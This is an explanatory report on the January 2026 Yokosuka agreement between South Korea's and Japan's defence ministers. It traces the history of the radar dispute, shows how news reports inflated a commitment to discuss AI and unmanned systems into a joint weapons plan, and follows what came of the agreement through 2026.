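# The January 2026 agreement between South Korea's and Japan's defence ministers on AI and unmanned systems

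## Why did South Korea and Japan seek closer defence ties after years of dispute?

South Korea and Japan are neighbours and both are allied with the United States, but not with each other. On 30 January 2026 their defence ministers, South Korea's Ahn Gyu-back and Japan's Shinjiro Koizumi, met in Yokosuka, a naval port south of Tokyo. They agreed to meet every year, to resume a naval search-and-rescue exercise last held in 2017, and to have their ministries discuss possible cooperation on artificial intelligence (AI), space and unmanned systems (aircraft, vessels and vehicles with no crew aboard). Seven years earlier the two ministries had broken off talks after each accused the other's forces of a dangerous act at sea.

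The United States has a separate defence treaty with each country, but no treaty obliges South Korea and Japan to defend each other. The closest they have come is a promise that the leaders of all three countries made in August 2023 to consult each other about shared threats. The Biden administration's *Joint Statement—Commitment to Consult* (2023) says the leaders did not intend this promise to create any legal obligation. Military cooperation between South Korea and Japan therefore depends on whether the governments of the day want it.

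### Colonial rule and the 1965 settlement

Japan ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 to 1945, and Shephard Media's *Japan rebukes S. Korea for weapons radar lock on military aircraft* attributed decades of icy relations to the legacy of that rule. The two countries established diplomatic relations by treaty in 1965, but they still disagree about what they settled then. According to Lee and Oba's *Hitting an All-Time Low* (2019), the Japanese government holds that the 1965 agreement settled all compensation claims "completely and finally", while South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in late 2018 that individuals could still seek compensation. The court ordered Japanese companies to pay Koreans they had used as forced labourers during the Second World War. One of those companies, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, is also a major Japanese military contractor.

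Opinion was divided within both countries. About 200 Japanese lawyers publicly supported the South Korean rulings, while many South Korean diplomats felt that a promise between two states had to be kept. But in a December 2018 poll by the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, 86% of Japanese respondents thought that the 1965 agreement had settled all the forced-labour claims. The South Korean government was also dissolving a foundation for the "comfort women", whom the Japanese military had forced into sexual slavery. By early 2019 the plaintiffs were trying to seize Japanese companies' assets, and Japan's finance minister was talking about tariffs.

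### The radar dispute

The military quarrel began during this period, on the afternoon of 20 December 2018, when a P-1 patrol aircraft of the Maritime Self-Defense Force, Japan's navy, came across the South Korean destroyer Gwanggaeto the Great in the Sea of Japan. The Self-Defense Forces are Japan's armed forces, whose role the country's 1947 constitution limits. The destroyer was helping a North Korean fishing boat in distress.

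According to Japan's Ministry of Defense, in *Regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel directing its fire-control radar* (2019), the ship then aimed its fire-control radar at the aircraft several times. A search radar repeatedly sweeps an area to find whatever is there, while a fire-control radar stays on one target and measures its position and speed so that missiles or guns can hit it. Being targeted by one may be the last warning an aircraft's crew gets before a shot. A code of conduct that both navies accepted in 2014 treats aiming such a radar as a simulated attack and suggests that commanders avoid it.

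South Korea's Ministry of National Defense denied all of it in its *Official Statement of the ROK MND regarding the JMSDF Patrol Aircraft Incident* (2019). After interviewing the crew, checking the ship's stored data and running two tests under the same conditions, the ministry concluded that no South Korean ship had switched on its fire-control radar that day. It demanded an apology for the flight itself. By Japan's published figures, the aircraft had come within about 500 metres of the ship at an altitude of about 150 metres, which Japan considered safe. The South Korean ministry wrote that its country's patrol aircraft normally fly at an altitude of 300 metres and stay at least 5,500 metres away. The Japanese ministry replied that its aircraft had photographed the same destroyer in the same way three times that year without complaint. The two sides also disagreed about radio contact. The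 aircraft's crew said they had called the ship on three frequencies. The South Koreans said they had picked up one call, through heavy noise, and had heard "Korea Coast" where the pilot said "Korea South".

An outsider cannot decide between these accounts. Japan had recordings of the radar waves and South Korea had the radar's specifications, so a finding that both could accept required comparing the two. Japan proposed this, but South Korea refused because the specifications were secret and, it said, disclosing them would mean changing the weapon systems on all its ships. It asked instead for Japan's precise frequency data. Japan published a processed sound file, which South Korea said had no date or bearing attached. If the two navies could not exchange the frequencies of one radar to end a public quarrel, they would not easily pool the sensor data on which much military AI depends.

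Japan ended the talks on 21 January 2019. A South Korean fleet commander's visit to Japan, planned for February, did not take place. The Japan Times (2019) reported that Japan cancelled a visit to the South Korean port of Busan by the helicopter carrier Izumo and other ships, although the ships were still to join a multinational exercise nearby. Japan also did not invite South Korea to its October naval review. All senior-level defence exchanges stopped for the first half of the year. Lee and Oba judged that neither government still saw the other as a valued partner, even against North Korea. In August 2019 South Korea gave notice that it would end GSOMIA, the 2016 agreement to protect the military secrets the two countries exchange, but it later suspended the notice. The search-and-rescue exercise also lapsed. The two navies had held it ten times since 1999, according to Asia News Network's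 *South Korea pulls out of joint search and rescue exercise*.

### How the two governments repaired relations

The thaw began in 2023, when South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, proposed a way to settle the forced labour dispute. Relations then improved quickly, according to a Kyodo report carried by Kazinform. That June the two countries' defence ministers met in Singapore for the first time since November 2019. They agreed only to work on preventing another radar incident, without trying to establish who had been right, and each side kept its position, Asia Business Daily reported in *Over 4 Years of Korea-Japan Patrol Plane Conflict*.

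Two months later Yoon, the Japanese prime minister Fumio Kishida and US President Joe Biden met at Camp David, the American president's country retreat. They agreed in the Biden administration's *Joint Statement by President Biden, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea* (2023) to hold yearly meetings of leaders, foreign ministers, defence ministers and national security advisers. They also planned a yearly three-way military exercise and aimed to share data on North Korean missile launches in real time by the end of 2023. They discussed AI under research, technology and international governance, but nobody at Camp David proposed working on it for military use.

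For ten months the two countries had a three-way security partnership with the United States while their own defence relations were still frozen. On 1 June 2024 their ministers, Shin Won-sik and Minoru Kihara, settled the radar dispute, again in Singapore. *Joint Press Statement by Minister of Defense of Japan* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2024) says the two navies would follow a new document on how their ships and aircraft should communicate when they meet at sea, and how their headquarters should reach each other. The ministers also agreed that their deputies would meet every year and that working-level talks and visits by senior officers would resume. The ministry's *Japan-ROK Defense Ministers' Meeting* (2024) reported that these talks and visits were under way again by July. The settlement did not establish what had happened in December 2018. It was probably the only one on offer, but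 it leaves both governments free to return to their old accusations.

The exercise promised at Camp David began later that month under the name Freedom Edge. The name combines those of two older drills with the United States, South Korea's Freedom Shield and Japan's Keen Edge, according to Asia Business Daily's *From Today, Trilateral Military Exercises of South Korea, the United States*. A second round followed that year. In the third, on 15–19 September 2025, the three forces practised defence against ballistic missiles and aircraft, attacks on surface ships, boarding, medical evacuation, refuelling at sea and cyber operations, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *Freedom Edge 2025* (2025). A fourth started on 7 September 2026.

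By January 2026, none of the three leaders from Camp David was in office. Lee Jae Myung had become South Korea's president in June 2025, and Sanae Takaichi had become Japan's prime minister that October. *South Korea and Japan Cement Bilateral Security Ties* (2024), written by Christopher Johnstone and Victor Cha for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had warned that different leaders might reverse the gains for short-term political ends. Lee and Takaichi instead kept up what both governments call shuttle diplomacy, in which the leaders take turns visiting each other. *The Lee–Takaichi Summit in Nara (Jan.2026)* (Choi, 2026) counts Lee's visit to Takaichi's home city of Nara on 13 January 2026 as his sixth meeting with a Japanese prime minister in about seven months. Takaichi visited Lee's home town, Andong, on 19 May.

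Security was a secondary topic at the Nara summit. *Japan-ROK Summit Meeting (Summary)* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, mentions the importance of security cooperation in general terms. It is more specific about supply chains, organised fraud and DNA tests on human remains from the Chosei coal mine, presumed to be those of victims of an accident there. Choi, who saw the visits becoming routine rather than exceptional, also called the security discussion "relatively general" and noted that Japan spoke of denuclearising North Korea, while South Korea spoke of denuclearising the Korean Peninsula. She thought the two governments were coping with forced labour, the comfort women and other old disputes by staying silent about them.

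### The pressures at the start of 2026

North Korea fired ballistic missiles twice in the month of the Yokosuka meeting. The missiles fired on 4 January flew about 900 kilometres, and AP's *North Korea test-fires ballistic missiles before South Korean president's visit to China* (2026) noted that Lee was hours away from leaving for Beijing. Those fired on 27 January, three days before the defence ministers met, flew about 350 kilometres. South Korea tracked them and passed the information to Japan, as ABC News (2026) reported, whereas in 2019 the two militaries had barely been communicating.

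North Korea's dealings with Russia made its missiles more worrying. In May 2025 the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven UN member states, reported that North Korea had sent Russia more than 20,000 containers of munitions, with as many as nine million artillery and rocket rounds, according to Reuters' summary. Yeung's *14,000 troops, 100 ballistic missiles and millions of munitions* gives the other figures in its title. More important for South Korea and Japan, the team found that Russia had in return supplied data that helped North Korea improve the performance of its missiles. The team is not a neutral body, because the eleven governments set it up after Russia had forced the UN's own monitoring panel to disband.

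Japan had a quarrel of its own with China. On 7 November 2025 Takaichi told parliament that an emergency over Taiwan involving warships and the use of force could threaten Japan's survival, which went further than her predecessors had gone. China claims Taiwan as its territory and demanded that she retract the remark. She did not. Sturdee (2026), in *Timeline of Japan and China's spat*, recorded what came next:

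- On 14 November China warned its citizens against travelling to Japan, and within days Japanese media reported a halt to seafood imports.
- On 6 December, by Japan's account, Chinese fighters twice locked radar on Japanese aircraft near Okinawa.
- On 29 December China began live-fire drills around Taiwan.
- On 6 January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses.

China's export ban is directly relevant to unmanned systems. It covers sales to military users, and the goods at stake include minerals essential for making drones and chips, The Kathmandu Post reported in *Japan condemns China's dual-use export ban as rare earth curbs loom* (2026). Japan still buys about 60% of its rare earths from China according to that report, and more than 70% according to the Japanese government.

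Doubts about the United States are harder to document, since neither government voices them in public. Unnamed sources told Reuters that US President Donald Trump had asked Takaichi not to escalate the dispute with China. Officials denied that he had advised her against provoking Beijing. When North Korea fired its missiles on 27 January, American and South Korean officials were discussing changes to their joint defence posture. Reuters described these in the headline of *North Korea fires missiles into sea* (2026) as talks on limiting the American role. Stronger evidence came in August 2026, when Trump ordered a cut in Ulchi Freedom Shield, a major US–South Korean exercise, and the allies halved it, as The Korea Herald reported in *S. Korea, US, Japan kick off 3-way military exercise* (2026). He cited the cost and his diplomacy with the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un. Freedom Edge, the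 exercise that includes Japan, went ahead on schedule. Some analysts cited in Hwang's *Freedom Edge drills highlight shifting US regional priorities* (2026) thought the contrast might mean that the American posture was increasingly aimed at China, though others said that deterrence need not suffer if the allies coordinated well.

### Stated motives and attributed ones

Both governments publicly cite North Korea and worsening regional security as their reasons. In their September 2025 statement, the defence ministers named the North's missiles and its military cooperation with Russia. At the Nara summit, Takaichi described an "increasingly severe" strategic environment in her joint press remarks, and Lee spoke of a "complex, unstable international order", according to DW. Both governments present their cooperation as supporting their ties with the United States. The Japanese summary of the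 summit does not mention China.

Journalists and analysts give reasons that the officials do not. Jiji Press, in *Japan, S. Korea Leaders Highlight Close Ties thru Interaction in Nara* (2026), attributed the frequent meetings to an inward-looking Trump administration and to China's behaviour. Bloomberg, in *Takaichi, Lee Drum Up Unity, Deepen Ties as China Tensions Flare* (2026), said Takaichi was countering Chinese efforts to divide American allies. Johnstone and Cha had already argued in 2024 that the two countries' interests were converging well beyond North Korea. They cited the ministers' June 2024 statement, which called the relationship essential for a "free and open Indo-Pacific" as well as for deterring the North. They also read it as a message that such partnerships did not depend on Washington, at a time when America's future role in the region was uncertain.

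Neither Trump's return nor the Taiwan quarrel can have started the recovery. The defence ministers began meeting again in June 2023 and settled the radar dispute a year later, while Biden was president and long before Takaichi's remark. Trump's return and the Taiwan quarrel more plausibly explain why two new leaders kept a policy that they could have dropped. China also seems to have been more of a motive for Japan than for South Korea. Lee visited China on 4–7 January, a week before going to Nara, which suggests that he had not taken Japan's side against Beijing. North Korea is the one motive that both governments state and that the evidence supports for both.

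### What "AI" and "unmanned" mean in defence

None of this explains why the ministers chose AI and unmanned systems, terms that are easily confused. "Unmanned" means only that a craft has no crew aboard. Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, such as navigating or selecting a target, without a person directing each step. It varies by task, so a drone may hold its altitude and navigate home by itself while a person does all the aiming. Military AI is software for work such as recognising objects in images, combining sensor readings, planning routes or predicting engine failures. Some of it runs aboard unmanned craft and can make them more autonomous, but much of it runs on computers in headquarters and does not control any craft.

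An unmanned machine need not be autonomous. For example, the pilot of a basic small attack drone in the war in Ukraine wears goggles that show the view from its camera and steers the drone by hand until it hits.

A machine can be both unmanned and autonomous without being a weapon. For example, navies hunt for mines with small underwater vehicles that carry nothing that could sink a ship. These vehicles dive, follow a programmed search pattern, record sonar images of the seabed and return to the ship without anyone steering them.

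## What did the ministers agree in Yokosuka?

AI and unmanned systems appear only in the last sentence of the joint press statement that Ahn and Koizumi issued on 30 January 2026 (the Yokosuka statement). The official Japanese text, from Japan's Ministry of Defense, has six short paragraphs, mostly about visits, exchanges and a rescue exercise.

Officials had probably settled the wording before the ministers met, since the ministers had little time to draft it themselves. Japan's Ministry of Defense had scheduled the meeting for 2:15 p.m. at the Maritime Self-Defense Force's district headquarters. By 3:58 p.m., the two men had also played table tennis and Koizumi was briefing reporters.

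### Visits, exchanges and the rescue exercise

The ministers' firmest commitment was to visit each other's countries and meet every year, which neither government had managed before. When Koizumi's predecessor, Gen Nakatani, went to Seoul in September 2025, no Japanese defence minister had been to South Korea for ten years. Before 2026, the two countries' ministers had exchanged visits within a single year only twice, most recently 23 years earlier, according to *Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Sunday, June 28, 2026* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026). Koizumi told reporters in Yokosuka that he would make the next trip, and he went to Seoul in June 2026.

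The ministers also confirmed that their forces would step up exchanges of personnel and units. They welcomed two exchanges from earlier that month. Officer candidates from Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force had met students of the Korea Army Academy at Yeongcheon, and the South Korean air force's aerobatic team, the Black Eagles, had stopped for the first time at the Japanese air base in Naha, Okinawa.

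As part of the same effort, the ministers agreed to resume SAREX, a lapsed search-and-rescue exercise in which the two navies practise responding together to an accident at sea near the Korean Peninsula, but they set no date. The navies had planned to revive it in November 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea and Japan Resume Naval Search and Rescue Exercise After 9 Years*, but a dispute over refuelling the Black Eagles halted defence exchanges. The mood improved only after Ahn and Koizumi spoke by telephone on 26 December. The ministers described the exercise as humanitarian, which probably makes it easier to defend to voters in either country who dislike military ties with the other.

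### North Korea and the United States

The ministers made general commitments on security, without attaching new measures. They agreed to work together for peace and stability as the region's security environment worsened, and to continue their two-way cooperation and their three-way cooperation with the United States. They also reaffirmed their will to achieve the complete denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula and a permanent peace there.

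The Yokosuka statement does not name North Korea, although the North had fired ballistic missiles three days earlier. It does not mention China or Russia either. On denuclearisation, the ministers used South Korea's wording from the Nara summit, which covers the whole peninsula, rather than Japan's. Nakatani had accepted the same wording in September, so this was not a new concession by Japan.

Koizumi's account of the meeting follows the statement closely on most points. In his opening remarks, published in the ministry's translation as *Press Conference by Defense Minister Koizumi on Friday, January 30, 2026* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026), he covered the yearly visits, the exchanges, SAREX and the technology talks in that order. He said the ministers had exchanged views on North Korea, but he didn't mention denuclearisation or the United States. Both are in the statement that he and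 Ahn issued the same day, so the omission is hardly a sign of disagreement. He dwelt on having received Ahn in his home town, as Takaichi had received Lee in hers, and on their table tennis, which Ahn plays daily. He said the rally set a precedent for advancing cooperation "rather than trying to score against each other".

Ahn's published remarks were just as personal. A spokesman for his ministry told Stars and Stripes (2026), a newspaper for the American armed forces, that Ahn was encouraged that "difficulties were resolved through active communication" and hoped the two countries would become close in every way, not just in distance. None of the remarks the spokesman relayed concerned AI.

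### The sentence on technology

The ministers confirmed that their defence authorities would hold discussions to explore cooperation in advanced science and technology, such as AI, unmanned systems and space. Their stated aim was to develop defence ties in a future-oriented and mutually beneficial way.

This sentence commits the two sides only to talks. The talks are meant to explore cooperation, so the ministers had not yet decided whether to cooperate on AI and unmanned systems, let alone how. If officials met once and found nothing worth doing together, they would have done everything the sentence requires.

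The subject matter is almost as open, because the three fields are examples and officials could add others or leave one out. The ministers listed AI, unmanned systems and space side by side without linking AI to unmanned systems, so talks about using AI to sort satellite images or predict engine failures would fit the sentence as well as talks about drones. The sentence does not contain the word "weapon", but the ministers did not rule weapons out.

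In the Japanese wording, the ministers "agreed" on yearly visits and on SAREX but "confirmed" that the technology discussions would take place. "Confirmed" does not necessarily mean a weaker commitment. The ministers also used it for exchanges of personnel and units, some of which had already happened, and it suits a subject the two ministries had taken up before, as they had with AI.

### What was new since September 2025

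Ahn and Nakatani had named the same three fields in the joint press statement they issued in Seoul on 8 September 2025. The table compares that statement with the Yokosuka text. Both are from Japan's Ministry of Defense.

| Subject | 8 September 2025 (Ahn and Nakatani) | 30 January 2026 (Ahn and Koizumi) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers' visits and meetings | More active, with no set interval | Every year |
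| Exchanges between the forces | A South Korean military band to play at a Japanese festival | More exchanges of people and units |
| SAREX | Not mentioned | To be held, with no date |
| North Korea | Its nuclear and missile threats, and its growing military ties with Russia | Not named |
| Denuclearisation of the Korean Peninsula | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed, with permanent peace added |
| AI, unmanned systems and space | Explore the possibility of cooperation | Hold discussions between the defence authorities to explore cooperation |

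The two countries' defence ministers had already named the same fields of technology in September 2025, four months before the Yokosuka meeting. In September they decided to explore possible cooperation without saying how, and in January they added a commitment to hold discussions. Nakatani used much the same words as the September decision when he told reporters in Seoul that the two men had concurred on "exploring possible cooperation" (*Extraordinary Press Conference by Defense Minister Nakatani on Monday, September 8, 2025*, Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025). The January wording dropped "possible", but that change is too small to support much of a conclusion.

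The commitment to talk is modest, but outsiders can check whether officials have met more easily than whether two ministries are exploring a possibility. The months between the statements suggest why this mattered. Koizumi and Ahn first met as ministers in Malaysia on 1 November 2025, and agreed to carry out what Ahn and Nakatani had settled in September. *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025), the Japanese release, lists regular consultations and exchanges of people as the items to pursue, but does not mention AI, unmanned systems or space. By contrast, when the two ministers met in Seoul on 28 June 2026, they welcomed the discussions on AI that their defence authorities had held, according to the joint statement published by Japan's Ministry of Defense.

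Even so, the Japanese ministry treated technology as a minor part of the January meeting. Four months later, *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2026) summarised the outcome as an agreement on "activating the defense cooperation and exchange".

### How news reports changed the wording

Many readers outside the two countries will have learned of the agreement through news reports such as Kim (2026), *South Korea, Japan defence ministers agree to upgrade cooperation*, published by Reuters on the day of the meeting. Citing South Korea's defence ministry, Kim reported in the opening sentence that the two sides "plan to work together in incorporating artificial intelligence and unmanned weapon systems", although the ministers had left the subject until last.

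Kim's version describes unmanned systems as weapons and omits space, which the Yokosuka statement included. It also presents the ministers' talks about whether to cooperate as a plan to do so, and "incorporating" suggests that both militaries had already decided to bring the technology into their forces together. Someone who read only Kim could reasonably conclude that South Korea and Japan had started a joint arms programme.

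Kim cited the ministry in Seoul, but other reports that drew on South Korean sources make it unlikely that the South Koreans described the deal more boldly than the Japanese did. Asia Business Daily, which is based in Seoul, wrote that the ministers had agreed to start discussions between defence authorities "to explore cooperation" in AI, unmanned systems and space, which matches the Japanese text almost phrase for phrase. ANI's *S Korea, Japan defence ministers hold talks* (2026), which relied on the South Korean news agency Yonhap and its quotations from the joint press release, also says the ministers agreed to explore ways of cooperating, in areas "ranging from artificial intelligence to space". Neither report mentions unmanned weapons. The Reuters wording could still come from a separate, looser announcement by the South Korean ministry, but a slip in summarising or translating is the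 simpler explanation.

The wording then became more definite as other outlets reused it. StratNews Global's *South Korea, Japan Agree To Upgrade Defence Cooperation*, a version of the same story, drops the word "plan" and reports that the ministers agreed to work together on incorporating AI and unmanned weapon systems. The summary above the article, however, refers only to "unmanned systems".

The Japanese agency Jiji Press made a smaller change of the same kind. *Japan, S. Korea Defense Chiefs Agree on Mutual Visits* (2026) begins by reporting that the ministers agreed to cooperate on technologies such as AI, but later correctly describes the joint statement as calling for discussions to seek cooperation. It also reports that they vowed to work with the United States on North Korea's nuclear and missile development, a subject they had named in September but not in the January text. Stars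 and Stripes came closest to the original, reporting an agreement "to discuss cooperation" in the three fields.

The official text should be enough to establish what the ministers agreed, but not to predict what their officials will end up discussing. Armed drones would fall within "unmanned systems", and the talks could in principle lead to a joint weapons project. But that would require further decisions, which the ministers did not make in Yokosuka.

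### What a joint press statement commits a government to

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever the parties call it. Whether a document is a treaty depends on whether the governments meant to bind themselves legally, which lawyers judge mainly from the wording and the circumstances.

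A joint statement can pass that test. In 1978 the International Court of Justice considered a joint communiqué by the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey, which Greece said obliged Turkey to accept a court case about the Aegean seabed. The judges knew of no rule that prevented a communiqué from being a binding agreement, but based on this one's terms and context, they found that it did not commit Turkey to do so.

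The Yokosuka statement would be much harder to treat as a legally binding agreement. It recounts in the past tense what the two ministers welcomed, agreed and confirmed at a meeting. The published text has no signatures, numbered articles or date of entry into force, and no procedure for withdrawing or settling disputes. In any case, a court would find very little to enforce in a promise to discuss whether to cooperate.

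Either government could drop the Yokosuka commitments without notifying anyone, whereas leaving GSOMIA, the agreement on military secrets, requires formal notice. The three leaders at Camp David had stated that they were taking on no legal obligations. Ahn and Koizumi included no such statement, but their text hardly needs one.

The pressure to keep these promises is therefore political. A minister who skips a yearly visit breaks no law, but journalists and the other government can easily notice. The sentence on technology is much vaguer, so the ministers are under less pressure to act on it. They named no project, budget or deadline, and they made no office responsible for the discussions. They also did not say how senior the officials should be, or whether engineers and companies would take part.

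Ahn and Koizumi did not say whether the new talks would take place in an existing forum or in a separate group. Shin and Kihara were more precise when they settled the radar dispute in June 2024. They named the channels they wanted, such as the yearly talks between deputy ministers. Japan's Ministry of Defense recorded that the two governments would use these channels to work out the substance of their future security cooperation, so a forum for discussing AI already existed in January 2026.

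## What has come of the agreement since January 2026?

By early December 2026 the two governments had kept the Yokosuka promises that are easiest to verify. Koizumi had visited Seoul, and the two navies had held their rescue exercise. The defence ministries had also held the promised talks on AI but had published almost nothing about them. It is unclear whether their officials had begun to discuss unmanned systems or space.

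### Meetings of ministers and deputies

On 8 April, Ahn and Koizumi talked by video link for 35 minutes. According to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's summary, *Japan-ROK Defense Ministerial Video Conference* (2026), they discussed Iran and North Korea's missile launches, and Koizumi thanked the South Korean air force for helping to transport Japanese nationals. The summary does not mention AI.

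A month later, on 7 May, senior officials from both countries' foreign and defence ministries met in Seoul for the fourteenth round of a security dialogue that began in 1998. This was the first round at vice-ministerial level. Directors-general had led the earlier ones, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and Japan Hold First Vice Ministerial Security Talks* (2026), and the two sides agreed to keep meeting regularly at the higher level. Regular meetings would be a change, because the dialogue has tended to lapse when relations soured. Japan's Ministry of Defense lists no rounds between December 2009 and April 2015, or between March 2018 and April 2023.

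The officials discussed North Korea, the Middle East and three-way exercises with the United States. The Japanese summary again leaves out AI. The Asia Business Daily reported that Japan was more interested than South Korea in an agreement to share military supplies. Japan was also more willing to go along with an American effort to direct three-way cooperation at China as well as North Korea.

Ahn and Koizumi met in person on 30 May at the Shangri-La Dialogue, a yearly security conference in Singapore. They set the rescue exercise for June and agreed to arrange Koizumi's trip to Seoul. Ahn called their frequent meetings "ping-pong diplomacy", according to IANS's *South Korea, Japan hold joint maritime search drills after nine years* (2026). Koizumi said they met out of "necessity", not just goodwill or friendship.

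Koizumi arrived in South Korea on 27 June, less than five months after Ahn's visit to Yokosuka. Ahn took him by helicopter to Wonju Air Base, the home of the Black Eagles aerobatic team, and the two held formal talks in Seoul the next day. Chinese and Russian bombers had flown together near Japan on the day of the Wonju trip, and Koizumi told reporters that he and Ahn had promptly compared information about the flight. In their joint press statement of 28 June (the Seoul statement), the ministers counted this as their sixth meeting, which probably includes the April video link and a telephone call. They also declared that visits and meetings had become regular, which is early to say because they had promised yearly visits and only one year had passed.

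Koizumi's trip came nine months after the previous visit to South Korea by a Japanese defence minister, but some press coverage exaggerated how unusual it was. Gen Nakatani had visited on 8–9 September 2025 (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025, *Defense Minister Nakatani's Visit to the Republic of Korea*). *Korea, Japan defense chiefs agree to cooperate on AI* (Park, 2026) described Koizumi's trip as the first by a Japanese defence minister for bilateral talks in 11 years, and dated the last one to September 2015, when Nakatani also visited.

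The deputy defence ministers, South Korea's Lee Doo-hee and Japan's Atsushi Ando, met in Seoul on 8 September and in Tokyo on 9 October, more often than the one meeting a year required by the 2024 settlement of the radar dispute. At the September talks they agreed to keep coordinating closely with the United States, according to Japan's Ministry of Defense in *Vice Minister Ando's Participation in the Seoul Defense Dialogue (Overview)* (2026). The South Korean account, in The Korea Herald's *Senior defense officials of S. Korea, Japan reaffirm 3-way cooperation with US* (2026), also emphasises this coordination.

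The promise to increase exchanges of people and units is harder to check because the ministers set no number. In Seoul they agreed to develop ties between the Black Eagles and Japan's team, Blue Impulse. Their officials were also considering whether Japan should refuel South Korean aircraft regularly, according to Adnkronos' *Japan, S. Korea Defense Chiefs Pledge Efforts to Enhance Exchanges* (2026). Japan's refusal to refuel the Black Eagles had disrupted relations in November 2025, so a standing arrangement would remove one source of friction.

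### The rescue exercise

SAREX began in 1999, and the two navies held it every other year from 2003 to 2017, according to Jiji Press' *Japan, S. Korea Eyeing Joint Exercise in Early June* (2026). The tenth round took place in December 2017. Most reports put the gap that followed at nine years, but it was closer to eight and a half.

News agencies in the two countries still attribute that gap to different parts of the radar dispute. Japan's Jiji Press cites the South Korean ship's radar, while South Korea's Yonhap cites the Japanese aircraft's low flight, in a report The Korea Times carried as *S. Korea, Japan hold joint maritime search drills for 1st time* (2026). The Asia Business Daily's *Korea and Japan to Hold Naval Search and Rescue Exercise* adds another cause, a quarrel over the Japanese navy's Rising Sun flag at a 2018 fleet review in Jeju, South Korea.

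The eleventh round took place on 7 June 2026. Japan sent the Kongo, a 7,250-ton destroyer with the Aegis air-defence system, and an SH-60K helicopter. South Korea sent the Cheon Ja Bong, a 4,900-ton landing ship. *Japan-ROK Search and Rescue Bilateral Exercise* (2026), by Japan's Maritime Staff Office, gave the location as west of Japan's Goto Islands, while the South Korean navy gave it as southeast of Jeju. Both descriptions fit the international waters between Jeju and the Goto Islands.

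The crews were to search for a simulated vessel in distress, put out a fire on board and give emergency medical treatment. The Japanese helicopter crew also practised landing on the South Korean ship and taking off again, which matters because the nearest deck in a real rescue may belong to the other navy.

The Japanese programme included a "LINKEX", which the South Korean accounts leave out. QOSHE's *Beyond Search and Rescue* (2026), a repost of an article from The Diplomat, explains that this is a drill in sharing tactical data between ships and aircraft. Naval News' *Japan And South Korea Resume SAREX After Nine-Year Hiatus* (2026) treats the data drill and the helicopter landings as evidence of renewed interest in operating together. That seems fair, but neither navy published what data the ships exchanged. The positions of ships in a rescue drill are far less sensitive than the radar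 specifications that South Korea refused to disclose after 2018.

The head of the Maritime Self-Defense Force said at a press conference on 2 June that the two navies had continued to hold goodwill drills, multinational exercises and three-way exercises with the United States throughout the gap in SAREX, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's record. The revival of SAREX therefore mattered more politically than militarily. Ahn had said much the same in Singapore, where he spoke of its "symbolic and declarative significance".

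At their meeting in Seoul, the ministers agreed to develop SAREX further so that it would cover a wider range of accidents at sea. AsiaOne's *South Korea, Japan reaffirm denuclearisation goal, closer defence ties* (2026) reported on 28 June that they had agreed to "revive" the drills, but the exercise had already taken place three weeks before they met.

The Kongo and the Cheon Ja Bong trained in the western Pacific from 12 to 20 June with ships from Italy, Singapore and the Philippines. The programme published by Japan's Ministry of Defense includes practice in defending against drones, but the training had no stated connection to the technology talks. In late August, a South Korean and a Japanese submarine took part in an anti-submarine exercise with American and Australian forces, according to the ministry.

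### The talks on AI

In the Seoul statement, the ministers praised their regular visits and meetings, the return of SAREX, and discussions on AI between their defence authorities. Koizumi repeated the list to reporters that afternoon. Both governments agreed to the text, so there is little reason to doubt that the discussions took place.

Little else is known about the talks. Neither ministry appears to have published the date, the rank of the officials or the agenda, so nobody outside the two governments can tell how close the talks came to discussing weapons. The ministers promised the talks on 30 January and praised them on 28 June, so they probably took place between those dates. The Japanese summaries of the April video link, the May security dialogue and the Singapore meeting do not mention AI. AI may have come up briefly at one of these, but a separate meeting of less senior officials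 seems more likely, because the ministers listed the talks as a separate achievement alongside a naval exercise.

The two foreign ministries were much more open about a separate AI meeting, held in Tokyo on 5 February, six days after the defence ministers met in Yokosuka. The February meeting grew out of a joint science and technology committee that had met in November 2025, according to *The First ROK-Japan Foreign Ministries' AI Working Level Meeting Held* (2026), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The officials in charge were Shin Dong-min, who runs the South Korean ministry's division for international AI diplomacy, and Akira Kadomoto, who runs the Japanese ministry's division for economic diplomacy strategy.

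Shin and Kadomoto discussed national AI policies and cooperation on AI governance in bodies such as the United Nations and the G20. They also discussed "physical AI", the use of AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Much of that technology could also be used in military drones and vehicles, but the ministry's release mentions no military use and no defence officials, so it is not evidence that the defence ministries kept their promise.

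### How the wording on technology changed

The Seoul statement does not mention unmanned systems or space, both of which the ministers had named in January. Unmanned systems reappeared in October, in South Korea's account of the deputies' talks in Tokyo. The table's wording of the Seoul statement is from the Japanese text.

| Date in 2026 | Where the wording appears | Fields named | What the two sides would do |
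|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Yokosuka statement | AI, unmanned systems, space | Hold discussions to explore cooperation |
| 28 June | Seoul statement | AI and other advanced science and technology | Continue exchanging views |
| 28 June | Koizumi's remarks to reporters | The same, plus defence equipment and technology | Continue exchanging views, and hold discussions on equipment |
| 9 October | South Korean account of the deputies' talks | AI, unmanned systems | Push for cooperation and exchanges |

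The ministers may not have dropped unmanned systems in June, because "other advanced science and technology" is broad enough to include them. Perhaps they named only the one field in which their officials had something to report. If so, the talks on unmanned systems and space had not yet started, five months after the ministers promised them.

Another possible reason is public opinion in South Korea. Yonhap's report, carried as Bernama's *S. Korea, Japan Agree To Continue Defence Exchanges, Cooperation, Including In AI* (2026), suggested that the ministers had stressed aerobatics and rescue drills because many South Koreans, remembering colonial rule, are uneasy about direct military exchanges with Japan. Drones sound more like weapons than AI does, so the ministers may have left them out for the same reason. But South Korea's own defence ministry named unmanned systems in October, and it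 probably wouldn't have done so if the phrase were that awkward at home.

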